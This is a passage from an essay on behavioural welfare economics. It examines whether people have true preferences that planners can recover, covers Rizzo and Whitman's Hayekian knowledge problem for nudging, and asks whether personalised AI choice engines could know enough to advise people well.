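This combination violates Savage's own axioms. Within each problem, both gambles have the same result 89 percent of the time, and the choice over the remaining 11 percent is the same in both problems. Savage redescribed the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets and considered only the eleven tickets on which the results differed. He preferred the safer option, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

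Infante and colleagues reply that Savage used a third inclination to overrule one of the other two. There is nothing wrong with that, but another line of thought might have led him to reverse the first choice instead. Reflection gave him a preference he could live with, but that doesn't show he had held it all along.

Infante and colleagues stipulate that Joe's values don't settle the choice between cake and fruit, so their thought experiment shows that perfect reasoning can fail to produce a ranking, not that it usually fails. Some people who take the cake in front probably just didn't notice the fruit and would have preferred it. But Thaler and Sunstein appealed to latent preferences in cases where the display changes what people choose. To call a choice like Joe's an error, they have to show that it came from inattention and not from a gap in his values, and the change in his choice alone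 doesn't show that.

### Discarding suspect choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a more cautious method. They separate a person's options, such as cake and fruit, from "ancillary conditions", such as how the food is displayed, which may affect the choice but which the planner regards as irrelevant. If she picks the fruit over the cake under every condition, the planner may count it as better for her. If her choice varies with the conditions, the planner can't rank the two.

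That rule leaves a lot undecided, so Bernheim and Rangel allow the planner to discard suspect choices. A choice is suspect if the person made it under conditions that impaired her ability to attend to information, process it or carry out her decision. The planner then looks for consistency among the remaining choices.

This works well for electricity. A planner can discard the choices customers made from a confusing table of tariffs and keep the ones they made when the final prices were clear. It is much less useful for mugs, because both groups of students faced a simple question and neither seems to have been confused. If someone values a mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller, the planner can conclude that it is better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but not how it compares with $5. For the snacks, the planner has to decide, without help from the method, whether hunger impaired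 the late-afternoon choices or a full stomach impaired the ones after lunch.

Thoma sees the gaps as an advantage, since a ranking with gaps is the accurate one for a person whose preferences have gaps. She notes that the method can still support recommendations where people's interests are clear, as with pension defaults. The gaps are awkward for a choice architect, though, because a nudge can only work on people whose choices depend on context. The method does not rank the relevant options for these people unless the architect has an independent reason to discard some of their choices.

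Some economists fill such gaps by calculation. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to questions about hypothetical treatments were inconsistent. The economists proposed fitting those answers with a model of how people actually respond to risk, which allows for distorted weights on probabilities and a special aversion to losses. The doctor would then reset those features to the values that expected utility theory requires, and choose the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

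Infante and colleagues object that this treats the patient as though she had misjudged the probabilities, even though the questions stated them. Someone who has just been told that a risk is 1 percent will say 1 percent if asked how large it is. She may give that 1 percent more weight than the theory allows, but that isn't necessarily an error.

They allow that the doctor might reasonably use the calculation, as long as nobody calls the result the patient's true preference. They call this regularisation, and compare it to an economic model in which every job seeker has one home. Some real job seekers have two homes and others have none, so the economist has to assign each of them a single address. An assistant that must act while its user is asleep may similarly have to treat her conflicting instructions as if they expressed a single preference. That seems fine, provided it doesn't later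 tell her that it discovered what she really wanted.

### Hausman's replies

Hausman replied in 2016 that one can identify Joe's mistake without assuming an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes these facts about the real Joe as evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Friends routinely judge each other this way.

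Infante and colleagues respond by describing more of Joe's outlook. He cares a lot about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and, like Sugden's Jane, sees a place for spontaneity as well as resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. If he were in the cafeteria with too little money for the cake, he might regret having to eat the cheaper fruit. His regrets depend on where he is and what he is looking at. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self doesn't obviously help, since his answer may depend on the setting too.

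This is a good reply, but it assumes that Joe's regrets are symmetrical. A real person might regret the cake every time, even while eating it, and never regret the fruit. That would be decent evidence that a nudge toward fruit served his own judgement, though it wouldn't prove that he had a latent preference for fruit. Regret is still useful as long as the adviser hears about it in more than one setting, because an adviser who only meets Joe in front of the mirror will hear only the regrets he has there.

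Hausman also suggested eliciting people's preferences in conditions that present the alternatives without bias. But two methods can give different results even when neither is obviously biased. With certain pairs of options, people tend to pick one when they choose directly between them, but put a higher price on the other when they price each separately.

By 2022, Hausman had changed his mind. He now accepts that Infante and his co-authors are right about Thaler and Sunstein, and he proposes to save nudging by giving up the "as judged by themselves" standard. He describes a friend, a borderline diabetic on a diet, who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. Hausman says she could be wrong if she thinks the regret expresses her real values. Perhaps she is really an epicure who hasn't yet shaken off an ascetic upbringing.

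Hausman still calls the mousse a mistake, because it could be expected to harm her. His standard is a set of prudential rules of thumb: fruit is healthier than mousse, being healthier is good, and mousse has no other generally important benefit over fruit. Such rules are too rough to justify a ban, but he thinks they justify displaying the fruit more prominently, because anyone who wants the mousse can still have it.

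This is coherent, and probably close to how cafeteria managers think. I'm less sure that the rules are as uncontroversial as Hausman says. One well-known benefit of mousse over fruit is that many people enjoy it more, and Joe can't decide how much that matters. The rules also describe what is good for most people. A planner who can't talk to the diners has some excuse for relying on the rules, but an assistant with one user has less, because she can tell it what she cares about. In any case, Hausman has defended nudging and not the "as judged by themselves" standard, which he agrees can't do the job.

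### Consistency without an inner agent

One can keep the idea of purified preferences without claiming that they already exist inside anybody. Thoma reads them as the preferences a person ought to have, given her own desires and commitments, and would have if she were rational. Thoma cites Beck, who in 2023 defended purification by appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how she came by them. The idea is to change her attitudes as little as possible until they are consistent, and then see what she prefers.

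But several equally small changes may each make a person consistent. The dieter intends to lose weight, believes that a late pizza will stop her, and intends to order one anyway. She could become consistent by giving up either the pizza or the diet. Beck breaks the tie by bringing in further reasons, such as the general connection between health and well-being. That may produce a sensible recommendation, but the choice between the two then rests on something other than her own judgement.

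Thoma is willing to grant that rationality requires consistent preferences. Someone who keeps changing her mind between two flats can lose money to an estate agent who charges a fee for every switch. (Infante and colleagues find such arguments less convincing, since a person who refuses every exchange is also safe from the agent, whether or not she has a consistent ranking.) But even if the person choosing between flats ought to settle on some ranking, it doesn't follow that there is a particular ranking she ought to settle on. Thoma calls this mistaken inference the precision fallacy. Until the person has settled on a ranking, what is best for her by her own judgment may be indeterminate.

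Thoma's examples make this kind of indeterminacy look quite ordinary. In one, a row of flats runs from tacky to tasteful, and each differs from the next by something as small as a door handle. A person who cares about taste might see no difference between any two neighbouring flats and still clearly prefer the last to the first. In another, three flats differ in size, commute and distance from nature, and each beats one of the others on two of the three counts. Someone who counts advantages will prefer the second flat to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third. In neither example does weakness of will override a better judgement.

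Planners who overlook this may correct people who aren't harming themselves. They may also fill the gaps with their own values, which Thoma suspects already happens when advocates of nudging assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and when economists "debias" choices about risk in a way that imposes risk neutrality. She doesn't rule out relying on such values. If Joe has no preference between cake and fruit, steering him toward the fruit doesn't override a preference. But the planner should admit that the reason for steering him isn't Joe's judgement, and should be open to democratic control.

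She also notes that an economist could ask people to make their preferences precise, but that this would be impractical on a large scale and would leave nothing to purify. An assistant makes asking much more practical, but a user who has been wavering between two flats may pick one to end the conversation. That answer may tell the assistant only which flat to book.

The remaining reply is that true preferences can still serve as a standard even if they sometimes depend on context. Abrahamson (2024) argues in *Permissible preference purification* that economists should establish the source of each context-dependent choice, because the source determines whether they may correct it. This seems right to me, and it fits the cases that Infante and colleagues concede. If the dieter orders a pizza because she forgot her diet, a reminder corrects a lapse. If she orders it because pleasure matters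 more to her after a long shift, there is nothing to correct. However, this defence gives up the general presumption that a choice is a mistake if it varies with the frame, so someone has to find the source in each case.

### Sugden's alternative

Sugden would rather not look for latent preferences at all. Under the opportunity criterion he proposed in 2004, people should be able to get whatever they might want, whether or not their wants are consistent. If Joe wants cake at noon and fruit at one o'clock, a good arrangement lets him have either.

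The criterion comes with a different view of whom economists advise. Welfare economists usually address an imaginary planner who wants to benefit other people. Infante and colleagues suggest treating citizens as the principals and public officials as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices sometimes depend on context might still want their agents to respect those choices.

This avoids the inner agent, but it doesn't help Carolyn much with the display. Cake and fruit are both available wherever she puts them, so the arrangements offer nearly the same opportunities. The approach is also harder to apply to people who want fewer options, such as gamblers who lock themselves out of betting sites for five years, using one opportunity to give up many others.

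Lecouteux later tried to fill part of this gap in *The view from Manywhere* (2023), written with another economist, Ivan Mitrouchev. They agree with Sugden that economists should address individuals, but they think people may object to some of their own inconsistencies once they know about them. Their example is someone who regularly has lunch with colleagues at a restaurant that serves delicious, oversized desserts. Whether he orders one depends on his mood, the display and what his colleagues are having. If he does, he will probably be sleepy all afternoon.

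Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want people to compare the judgements they would make in different situations and reach their own conclusions. They don't want to defer to whatever people happen to feel when they choose, or to let a theorist work out what an enlightened version of them would choose. On their criterion, one situation is better than another if people in it are aware of more of the contexts in which they might face the choice.

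To make this precise, they distinguish between the features of an option that influence a person's choice, those he knows about and those he considers relevant. Context consists of the features that influence him but that he doesn't consider relevant. In one version of the example, the restaurant has put a cake slightly in front of the other desserts. The cake's position influences the customer, but he hasn't noticed it and wouldn't consider it relevant. He also doesn't know that the cake is sugar-free, which he would consider relevant. An adviser could tell him both facts without having any view on whether he should eat the cake.

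An adviser who talks to the chooser can do this much more easily than a cafeteria can. When the dieter asks for a pizza on Thursday night, her assistant could mention what she said on Monday, without treating it as the verdict of her real self. It could tell her that it has listed only three of the kitchens still open, and let her sort them by price or delivery time. If she still wants the pizza, it orders it. A doctor advising Thomas about his operation could likewise describe what he stands to lose by having it or by refusing it, and give him time to ask again.

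A person may not reach a stable judgement, and on Sugden's view the adviser then has nothing further to discover. The decision is the person's to make, but the adviser still influences it by choosing which of their other judgements to bring up, and when. An assistant that reminds a dieter of her diet whenever she orders a pizza, but never reminds her how much she enjoys pizza when she is planning the diet, favours the judgement she makes when planning over the one she makes when ordering.

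## The objection that planners lack the necessary knowledge

Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, may have no settled preference between them. If he does have one, whoever arranges the food would still have to find out what it is and whether moving the cake would help him act on it. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that no planner can learn enough about Joe and the other diners to expect to improve on the choices they make for themselves. They call this the knowledge problem, after Friedrich Hayek's case against central economic planning.

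### Hayek on planning

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists argued over whether a socialist government could plan an economy efficiently. Supporters of planning said it could in principle, given full information about resources, technology and what people wanted. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that this assumed away the main problem an economic system has to solve, which is how to use information that nobody holds in full. Different people hold fragments of it, some of them contradictory.

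Much of this knowledge is what Hayek called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", rather than scientific knowledge. Nearly everyone has some of it that others lack. A planning board may know the average cost of production in an industry, but a plant's owner needs to know the costs in that plant, which may be very different. Some of what the owner knows is tacit, so she can't easily put it into words. She may have a rough sense of how far she could speed up production before her workers' morale suffered, but be unable to write it down for the board.

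Hayek thought prices solve much of this problem. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. In his view, the plant owner can be wrong about her own costs, but the board would probably be more wrong, because it has less contact with the plant and less to lose from a mistake.

Sugden (2021) points out in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?* that applying this to cake reverses Hayek's concern. Hayek worried that people may have good reasons for their behaviour that a planner can't see, whereas economists who want to correct biases worry that people may be making mistakes that a planner can see and they can't. Both surely happen. A planner has to know which is happening in Joe's case, and she can't find out by looking at his tray.

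The analogy with markets is weak, though, because people get less feedback on their choices than firms do. A firm that misjudges its costs loses money, often quickly, but someone who misjudges how much cake is good for him may not notice any harm for thirty years. He also can't learn from prices what other people have discovered about their own appetites. So Rizzo and Whitman need some other reason to think that people use their self-knowledge well.

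Hands (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism: Making Rational Fools*, notes that ordinary policy analysis measures how much people want things by what they will pay for them. A planner who believes that people often buy what they don't really prefer can no longer use that measure and has no equally convenient replacement.

### What a planner would have to find out

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, listed six things that a paternalist would need to know: true preferences, the size of each bias, self-debiasing, effects on self-regulation, interactions between biases, and differences between people. A chapter of their later book *Escaping Paternalism* adds a seventh, counteracting behaviour, and Rizzo and Whitman (2021) repeat the longer list in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*. The longer list also counts help from friends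 and family among the ways people manage their own errors. For the sake of argument, Rizzo and Whitman grant that the planner knows all the relevant psychology and lacks only the particular facts.

Planners first need to know people's true preferences, because everything else depends on them. Suppose a woman is patient about money in one setting and impatient in another. As with the mugs and the snacks, her inconsistency doesn't show which preference is right for her. Economists who design taxes on unhealthy goods typically assume that the patient preference is the right one. Rizzo and Whitman suspect that this assumption reflects "certain intellectual middle-class values" (quoted in Dold's 2023 review of *Escaping Paternalism*).

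Even a planner who knew what a person preferred would still need to know the size of that person's bias. Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now over anything later. Suppose a dessert will do 10 units of harm to its eater's later health, and present bias leads her to count only 7. A tax of 3 units would correct her exactly. The same tax on someone who counts 9.5 would put him off desserts that he has good reason to eat. Economists' estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so nobody can set such a tax with much confidence. Nudges have the same problem, and their strength is harder to set. A cafeteria manager can move the cake back a metre, but she doesn't know how much present bias that corrects.

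People also manage their own errors, which economists call self-debiasing. They make resolutions, avoid certain shops, reward themselves for good behaviour, or ask a friend to keep an eye on them. These arrangements are personal and often invisible to outsiders. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of a diet that allows dessert at weekends. Someone who sees the dieter eat dessert on a Saturday will think she has slipped, when she is following her plan. Likewise, the user who orders a pizza late on Thursday might allow herself one takeaway a week, and an assistant that had heard only about the diet would mistake the order for a lapse. There is also considerable evidence that biases shrink when people decide in small groups, so a laboratory that tests people one at a time may find more bias than they show when they make decisions with others.

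Dold finds much of this convincing, but suspects some readers will know from experience that people are worse at overcoming their self-control problems than Rizzo and Whitman suggest. He adds that plenty of people want someone else to make difficult decisions for them. Gamblers who exclude themselves from betting sites for five years evidently don't think a resolution would be enough. Self-debiasing therefore makes the planner's measurements unreliable, and a planner who ignores it will overestimate people's biases. But it doesn't show that people can manage those biases on their own, so a critic who relies on it may underestimate them.

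Counteracting behaviour is a change people make elsewhere in their lives that offsets a policy's effect on one of their habits. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of a tax on sugary drinks. They report that there is no reliable evidence that drinking fewer of them makes people lose weight, perhaps because diet drinks don't satisfy hunger and people eat more to compensate. Someone might also eat a biscuit as a reward for giving up soda. A planner who measured only soda consumption would count the tax as a success even if people were eating more of other things.

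### Whether self-control grows with practice

A policy may also change how people regulate themselves. If the cafeteria hides the cake, Joe may drop his own rule of having it only on Fridays, and then have no rule to follow when he passes a bakery. Rizzo and Whitman go further and argue that the capacity for self-control deteriorates when outside controls replace a person's own. They cite a 2007 study by Matthew Gailliot and colleagues, in which people who practised self-control for two weeks became better at it, even in an unrelated area.

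This evidence is shaky. Lee and Kemmelmeier (2017), in *How reliable are the effects of self-control training?*, asked people to use their non-dominant hand more often for two weeks. They did no better than a control group on a physical test of self-control or on the Stroop task, a standard laboratory test of overriding an automatic response. They also didn't report having more self-control than the control group did.

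One failed replication is limited evidence, and the pooled results are more favourable. *Does Self-Control Training Improve Self-Control?* (2017), a meta-analysis of 33 published and unpublished studies, found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.42. Other meta-analyses are not independent confirmations. *Training Willpower* (2022) counts four on young adults, which drew on 33 training studies between them. Miles, Sheeran and colleagues also warn in *Does self-control improve with practice?* that many of the studies used passive control groups. The measured gains may therefore partly reflect effort, since people who have just spent two weeks on a training programme may try harder on the final test than people who did nothing in particular.

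Another weakness of the study that Rizzo and Whitman chose is that it depends on an effect whose existence psychologists have come to doubt. Gailliot and colleagues reported that practice reduced the "depleting effect" of suppressing stereotypes. Depletion is the supposed tendency of people to have less self-control just after they have used some, and if it doesn't exist, practice can't have reduced it. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, reanalysed a meta-analysis that had put the effect at 0.62 standard deviations. After they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, it was no different from zero. A later Registered Replication Report, a kind of study whose methods researchers fix in advance, also failed to find the effect, as *Too Exhausted to Perform at the Highest Level?* (2017) acknowledges while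 defending the theory.

So it's unclear whether the claim is true. Practice may help a little, but the evidence is too weak to support a policy argument. Even if training clearly improved self-control, that wouldn't show that self-control weakens when someone else moves the cake. Rizzo and Whitman don't need this stronger claim, because Joe can drop his Friday rule once the cafeteria makes it unnecessary, even if his willpower stays the same. A planner would still need to know whether he had such a rule and whether he would drop it.

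### When one bias offsets another

Psychologists usually study biases one at a time, but people have several at once, and some have opposite effects. Rizzo and Whitman describe someone with both present bias and overconfidence. Present bias makes her reluctant to work now for a later reward, but overconfidence makes her overestimate that reward, so she may end up working about as much as a rational person would.

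Suppose a task takes 80 units of effort now and will actually return 100 units of benefit later. Present bias leads her to count later returns at 0.7 of their value, and overconfidence inflates them by a factor of 1.4. She therefore values the return at 100 × 1.4 × 0.7 = 98, which is more than 80, so she makes the right decision and does the task. But if a well-meaning adviser first gives her a realistic idea of her abilities, she values the return at 100 × 0.7 = 70 and gives up on something worth doing.

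The adviser might have done better to treat the present bias instead, but that has its own cost, which shows up if the task becomes harder or easier while the true return stays at 100:

| Biases she has | What the return looks like | Does she do the task that costs 80? | Costs at which she would decide wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 98 | Yes | 98 to 100 |
| Present bias only | 70 | No | 70 to 100 |
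| Overconfidence only | 140 | Yes | 100 to 140 |
| Neither | 100 | Yes | None |

With both biases she is nearly always right. With either one alone, she makes mistakes over a wide range of tasks.

The sizes of the biases matter as much as their directions. A second person might have the same present bias but milder overconfidence, a factor of 1.1. The return looks like 77 to her, so she wrongly turns down the task. Curing her present bias raises that figure to 110, so she now makes mistakes only on tasks costing between 100 and 110, instead of those costing between 77 and 100. The same cure helps her but harms the first person, and a planner who had measured only present bias, even perfectly, could not tell the two apart.

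Hands connects this with a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. When several problems keep you from the best outcome, fixing only some of them doesn't necessarily bring you closer to it. The theorem doesn't imply that partial corrections usually do harm. If our first person were both pessimistic about her abilities and present-biased, both biases would make the return look too small, and correcting either would help. But the planner would have to know at least that her biases worked in the same direction.

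Graphic warnings on cigarette packets show how complicated this gets in practice. Their defenders say that frightening pictures make the danger vivid, which offsets smokers' weak willpower. One study that Rizzo and Whitman cite found that smokers already overestimate the danger of smoking, although another found that their beliefs are accurate. Many smokers supposedly also think that they personally will escape the danger. To work out how frightening the pictures should be, a planner would need to know the size of all three biases and how they combine. She could instead ask smokers whether they are glad of the pictures, as Sunstein's imaginary Ted is. Smokers would then be judging the overall effect, so she wouldn't need to measure each bias.

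### How much people differ

Every item so far varies from person to person. The best evidence on how much comes from Stango and Zinman's *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (2020), which tested 845 Americans for 17 biases using about an hour of questions and tasks, then tested them again three years later. The median person showed 10 of the biases, and nobody showed all 17. Demographic categories did little to predict which biases a person had. Biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated groups.

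People also err in opposite directions. Rizzo and Whitman report from the same research that 29 percent of the sample were present-biased about money and 37 percent were future-biased, giving later payments too much weight. For food, 15 percent were present-biased and 7 percent future-biased.

If the money figures are right, more people lean too far toward the future than toward the present, and a nudge to save more would push the larger group further in the wrong direction. The food figures give the cafeteria manager a better case for moving the cake, since present bias is about twice as common as its opposite. But nearly four fifths of people showed neither bias, and moving the cake affects them too.

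I hesitate to read much into the exact percentages. Nearly all the tasks involved hypothetical rewards, and a respondent who clicked carelessly through the money questions could have ended up in either group. "Bias" here also means departure from the economist's model of a consistent chooser, a standard that Sugden and his co-authors reject.

Stango and Zinman also found that the biases tend to go together, and that the 29 traits they measured, including cognitive skills and personality, reduce to eight underlying factors. One of these covers impatience and present bias about both food and money. A planner might therefore need to learn only eight things about each person. But she would still need to collect something like that hour of answers from everybody and then treat people differently, which most policies can't do. Everyone pays the same tax and walks past the same counter, so some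 people get too much correction and others too little. Whether the result is better than doing nothing depends on how many people fall into each group, and on how the planner weighs one person's gain against another's loss.

### Learning from people who choose well

To reduce the knowledge problem, Sunstein (2021) suggests in *Hayekian behavioral economics* that planners look at what real people choose in good conditions instead of guessing what they would choose in ideal ones. That article prompted Rizzo and Whitman's 2021 paper. Sunstein offers five tests, and Rizzo and Whitman have an answer to each.

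| Whose choices to follow | Sunstein's example | Rizzo and Whitman's rejoinder |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent choosers, whom the frame doesn't affect | Employees who make the same decision about a savings plan whether they have to opt in or opt out | The default may be relevant, because people can sensibly read it as a recommendation |
| Informed choosers | Car buyers who know what the fuel will cost | Nobody can say which information is relevant without knowing what the buyer wants |
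| Active choosers | People who must say yes or no to a programme | A forced choice removes inertia and procrastination but leaves every other bias |
| Choosers free of, say, present bias or unrealistic optimism | Shoppers who can easily see how much an efficient appliance will save them | Removing one bias may make the choice worse if another was offsetting it |
| Choosers with a broad view and enough attention | Customers who can see fees that sellers used to hide | Everyone's attention is limited, and nobody has said how much is enough |

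Most of the tests also face the objection that people who choose well may differ from everyone else in other ways. Those who understand pensions, for instance, tend to be richer and better educated, and might save more for those reasons alone. A low earner who understood pensions perfectly might still save less because they need the money this month. Sunstein acknowledges that his method works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. He then writes, "But suppose that there is no such heterogeneity." Rizzo and Whitman reply that this assumes away the problem in dispute.

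An experiment can overcome part of this problem, because researchers can inform people who wouldn't have informed themselves. The economists Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel did so with car buyers. They translated fuel savings into things like trips to Hawaii, and used a quiz to make sure that people had understood. The information made no significant difference to which cars people bought. Rizzo and Whitman point out that this result has many possible explanations. Buyers may care more about legroom and acceleration than about fuel, or they may have forgotten the information by the time they reached the showroom, or never believed it. But the experiment did make it much less likely that people buy cars that use a lot of fuel because nobody has told them what the fuel costs. Planners can learn from informed choosers, even if they learn less than Sunstein hopes.

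Another study of cars shows how hard the next step is. In 2012, two manufacturers admitted that they had overstated the fuel economy of some models. The official ratings fell overnight, although the cars were the same as before. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues found that for every extra dollar a buyer could now expect to spend on fuel, the price of the car fell by only 15 to 38 cents, and they concluded that buyers are short-sighted. Sugden disagrees. A buyer may also use the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, such as her experience of similar cars, what friends have told her, or how gently she drives. After the scandal, she also had good reason to distrust official ratings.

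Sunstein (2021), in *‘Come on, man!’ On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, calls this an "explainawaytion", the economist Matthew Rabin's word for a clever story that explains away an inconvenient finding. He says somebody should test it, which seems fair. Sugden offers no data, but Gillingham and colleagues do have to assume that buyers took the ratings at face value. A survey of what buyers expected to spend on fuel would help settle the matter.

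A different problem with the attention test is that a planner can't easily fail it. If well-informed people choose something she didn't expect, she can always say they weren't paying enough attention. To rule this out, she would have to decide what counts as enough before she saw the results.

Sunstein pleads "nolo contendere" (no contest) to the charge of not having addressed the seven kinds of knowledge, since that wasn't the purpose of his article. He adds that the approach isn't his own view, because he treats people's welfare, not their choices, as decisive. But he insists that some cases are easy. If he buys an apple thinking that it is an orange, he has made a mistake, and nobody needs a theory of preference to see it.

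Rizzo and Whitman call this an appeal to obviousness. In Sunstein's example, Jones pays more for one of two radios, and Sunstein stipulates that the radios are identical to Jones. A shop assistant watching a real customer would have to find out whether he preferred the look of the more expensive one.

Rizzo and Whitman are right about the shop, but the shop assistant can still say, "These two are the same inside." If the customer likes the walnut finish, he has lost only a few seconds. A text message reminding a patient to take his pills is similar, because a wrong guess about him does little harm. Rizzo and Whitman themselves say that a coercive policy requires more knowledge than a gentle one. Their objections are much stronger against Sunstein's main example in this exchange, a fuel economy mandate that no buyer can decline, than against a label.

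### Friends and doctors

Friends and doctors don't have this knowledge either. A doctor who advises a patient to have an operation hasn't measured the patient's present bias and doesn't know how it interacts with his optimism. Rizzo and Whitman present their list as the facts a policymaker must discover to have "a reasonable chance" of improving on people's own decisions, but people give most advice without those facts, and it plainly isn't worthless.

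Their partial answer is to count advice from friends as a form of self-debiasing. A friend usually helps because someone has asked him to, with a problem she has identified herself. He can find out what she wants, see how things turn out and change his advice. He also has only one person to think about, so differences between people hardly matter. Hausman, whom Hands quotes, allows that a close acquaintance might work out someone's true preferences with psychiatric help, but says that policymakers never will. A doctor knows the patient less well than a friend does, but can still ask questions, and the patient can say no. An AI assistant's position is closer to that of these advisers than to a ministry's, but it may not learn enough about its user to do their job.

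A harder problem for Rizzo and Whitman is that the person herself lacks some of the knowledge on their list. She probably knows her own tastes and rules better than anyone, but if she knew exactly how overconfident she was, she would no longer be overconfident. Hayek compared what planners know with what individuals know, so her ignorance counts as well as the planner's. Sometimes a stranger will judge better than she does. Sunstein mentions a person who says she will finish a project on February 1 and finishes on April 15. Anyone who knows how late such projects usually run could have warned her without knowing anything about her.

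Dold has a related complaint about the procedure that Rizzo and Whitman recommend in their book. Under this procedure, analysts should first look for signs that people already have their choices under control. If they find none, they should ask whether people really want to change or are only saying so. They should consider government paternalism only if people do want to change and can't find a way to do it themselves. Dold notes that Rizzo and Whitman accept such a wide range of behaviour as rational that it is unclear how anyone would complete the first two steps. If no proposal could pass them, the procedure is of little use for identifying bad proposals.

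Dold suggests giving more attention to "boosts", which teach people a skill and leave the choice to them. For example, people can learn to turn a statement about relative risk into a count of how many people in a thousand will fall ill. The teacher doesn't need to know what the learner truly prefers. Someone still has to judge which skills are worth learning, but if they judge badly, the learner loses a few hours and can still choose as she likes.

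## The case that a personalised AI can know enough

Friends and doctors can give good advice without most of the facts on Rizzo and Whitman's list, but few people have a friend who understands pensions, car engines and health insurance. Sunstein thinks AI could give nearly everyone such an adviser.

### Choice engines

*Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) sketched the idea of a choice engine, which takes some information about a person and her preferences, then recommends one or more options. Sunstein developed the idea at length in *Brave New World?* (2024). Someone buying a laptop, for example, might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and has at least eight hours of battery life. A choice engine need not use AI, but a chatbot can serve as one. Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and it suggested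 eight breeds. He calls this an excellent answer that almost perfectly matched his tastes, though his favourite, the Labrador, came second.

That is weak evidence of personalisation, because ChatGPT had two facts about him and would probably have given much the same list to anyone else in the suburbs who likes large dogs.

Sunstein's better argument starts with the problems of giving everybody the same nudge. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than the people they are meant to help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same fault, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. He concludes that a nudge can have the intended effect on average and still do harm.

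Suppose ten people eat in a cafeteria that puts up calorie labels. Six of them already eat sensibly, but the labels lead each to skip a dessert she would have enjoyed and lose 1 unit of welfare. The other four eat more than they would like, but the labels influence only one of them, who gains 5 units. Total welfare falls by 1, even though the labels look successful because seven people eat less. If the labels had been shown only to the other four, total welfare would have risen by 5.

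A choice engine could in principle treat the ten differently. For someone buying a car, it would ask what she cares about, add up the fuel costs and label the options Good, Better and Best, or mark one "Best For You". In one of Sunstein's examples, a car costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 over ten years. Present bias might lead her to neglect the savings, but a computer can easily include them. She can still buy the other car. A moderately paternalistic engine might ask whether she is sure or make her click several times. A highly paternalistic one might forbid the purchase, but then it would no longer be libertarian.

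### Whether the chooser still knows best

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) links choice engines to the liberal case for freedom of choice. He emphasises that case's "epistemic foundations" in Hayek and the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill argued that people should choose for themselves partly because they know their own circumstances best, while outsiders have to rely on general presumptions that may not fit the individual.

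In the Cosmos Institute essay *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord, a critic of the paper, points out that if people should be free to choose because they know best, that reason weakens when AI comes to know better. An AI system may remember a person's medical history better than she does, track her spending more closely, and have a record of mistakes she would rather not admit. Because it has this information about her, it has less need to rely on presumptions about people in general.

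Sunstein wants people to remain free to reject what a choice engine recommends, because they care about different things. He says "liberal AI" is not an oxymoron, the same claim he and Thaler made about libertarian paternalism in 2003.

The argument is strongest as a comparison between the engine and the car buyer. The engine doesn't need complete information about the buyer, any more than Hayek's plant owner had to be right about all her costs. It only has to be more accurate than the buyer on the point on which it advises her. If she would misjudge her fuel costs by $2,000 and the engine's estimate is off by $500, she is better off with the estimate.

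But who knows more can depend on the subject. The engine probably knows more than she does about fuel, and less about how much legroom is worth to her. It needs both to rank two cars, and being right about fuel doesn't make up for a bad guess about legroom.

### Local knowledge at headquarters

Economists have begun to ask whether AI undermines Hayek's argument about firms. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a business with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Each manager knows things about her neighbourhood that she can't easily put into words, and her café is worth little without that knowledge. If she can't pass this knowledge on, the business does best when she owns the café, because ownership gives her a reason to keep learning what her customers like.

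AI could turn much of this knowledge into data that headquarters can use. Headquarters can then take over the cafés and coordinate them. In the model, this is sure to produce more value if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get without headquarters. If she could get half of it on her own, the condition holds only if coordination makes her effort more than 2.5 times as productive.

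Some of this happened before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies headquarters used a computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that Walmart can now learn from its sales data things that only a shopkeeper might once have known, such as a certain customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream.

The ice cream example suggests that knowledge of a person's tastes can be passed on to an assistant. But the model's case for moving the decision as well depends on a need for coordination, and one woman's dinner doesn't have to fit in with anybody else's. With nothing to coordinate, λ is 1 and the condition can't hold. On this account, an assistant could learn a great deal about its user and still have no reason to decide for her. The model also suggests that letting the assistant decide may weaken the user's incentive to work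 out what she likes, just as a manager who doesn't own her café has less incentive to study the neighbourhood.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may always struggle to learn people's preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones, but they expect AI's other disadvantages to shrink as it improves.

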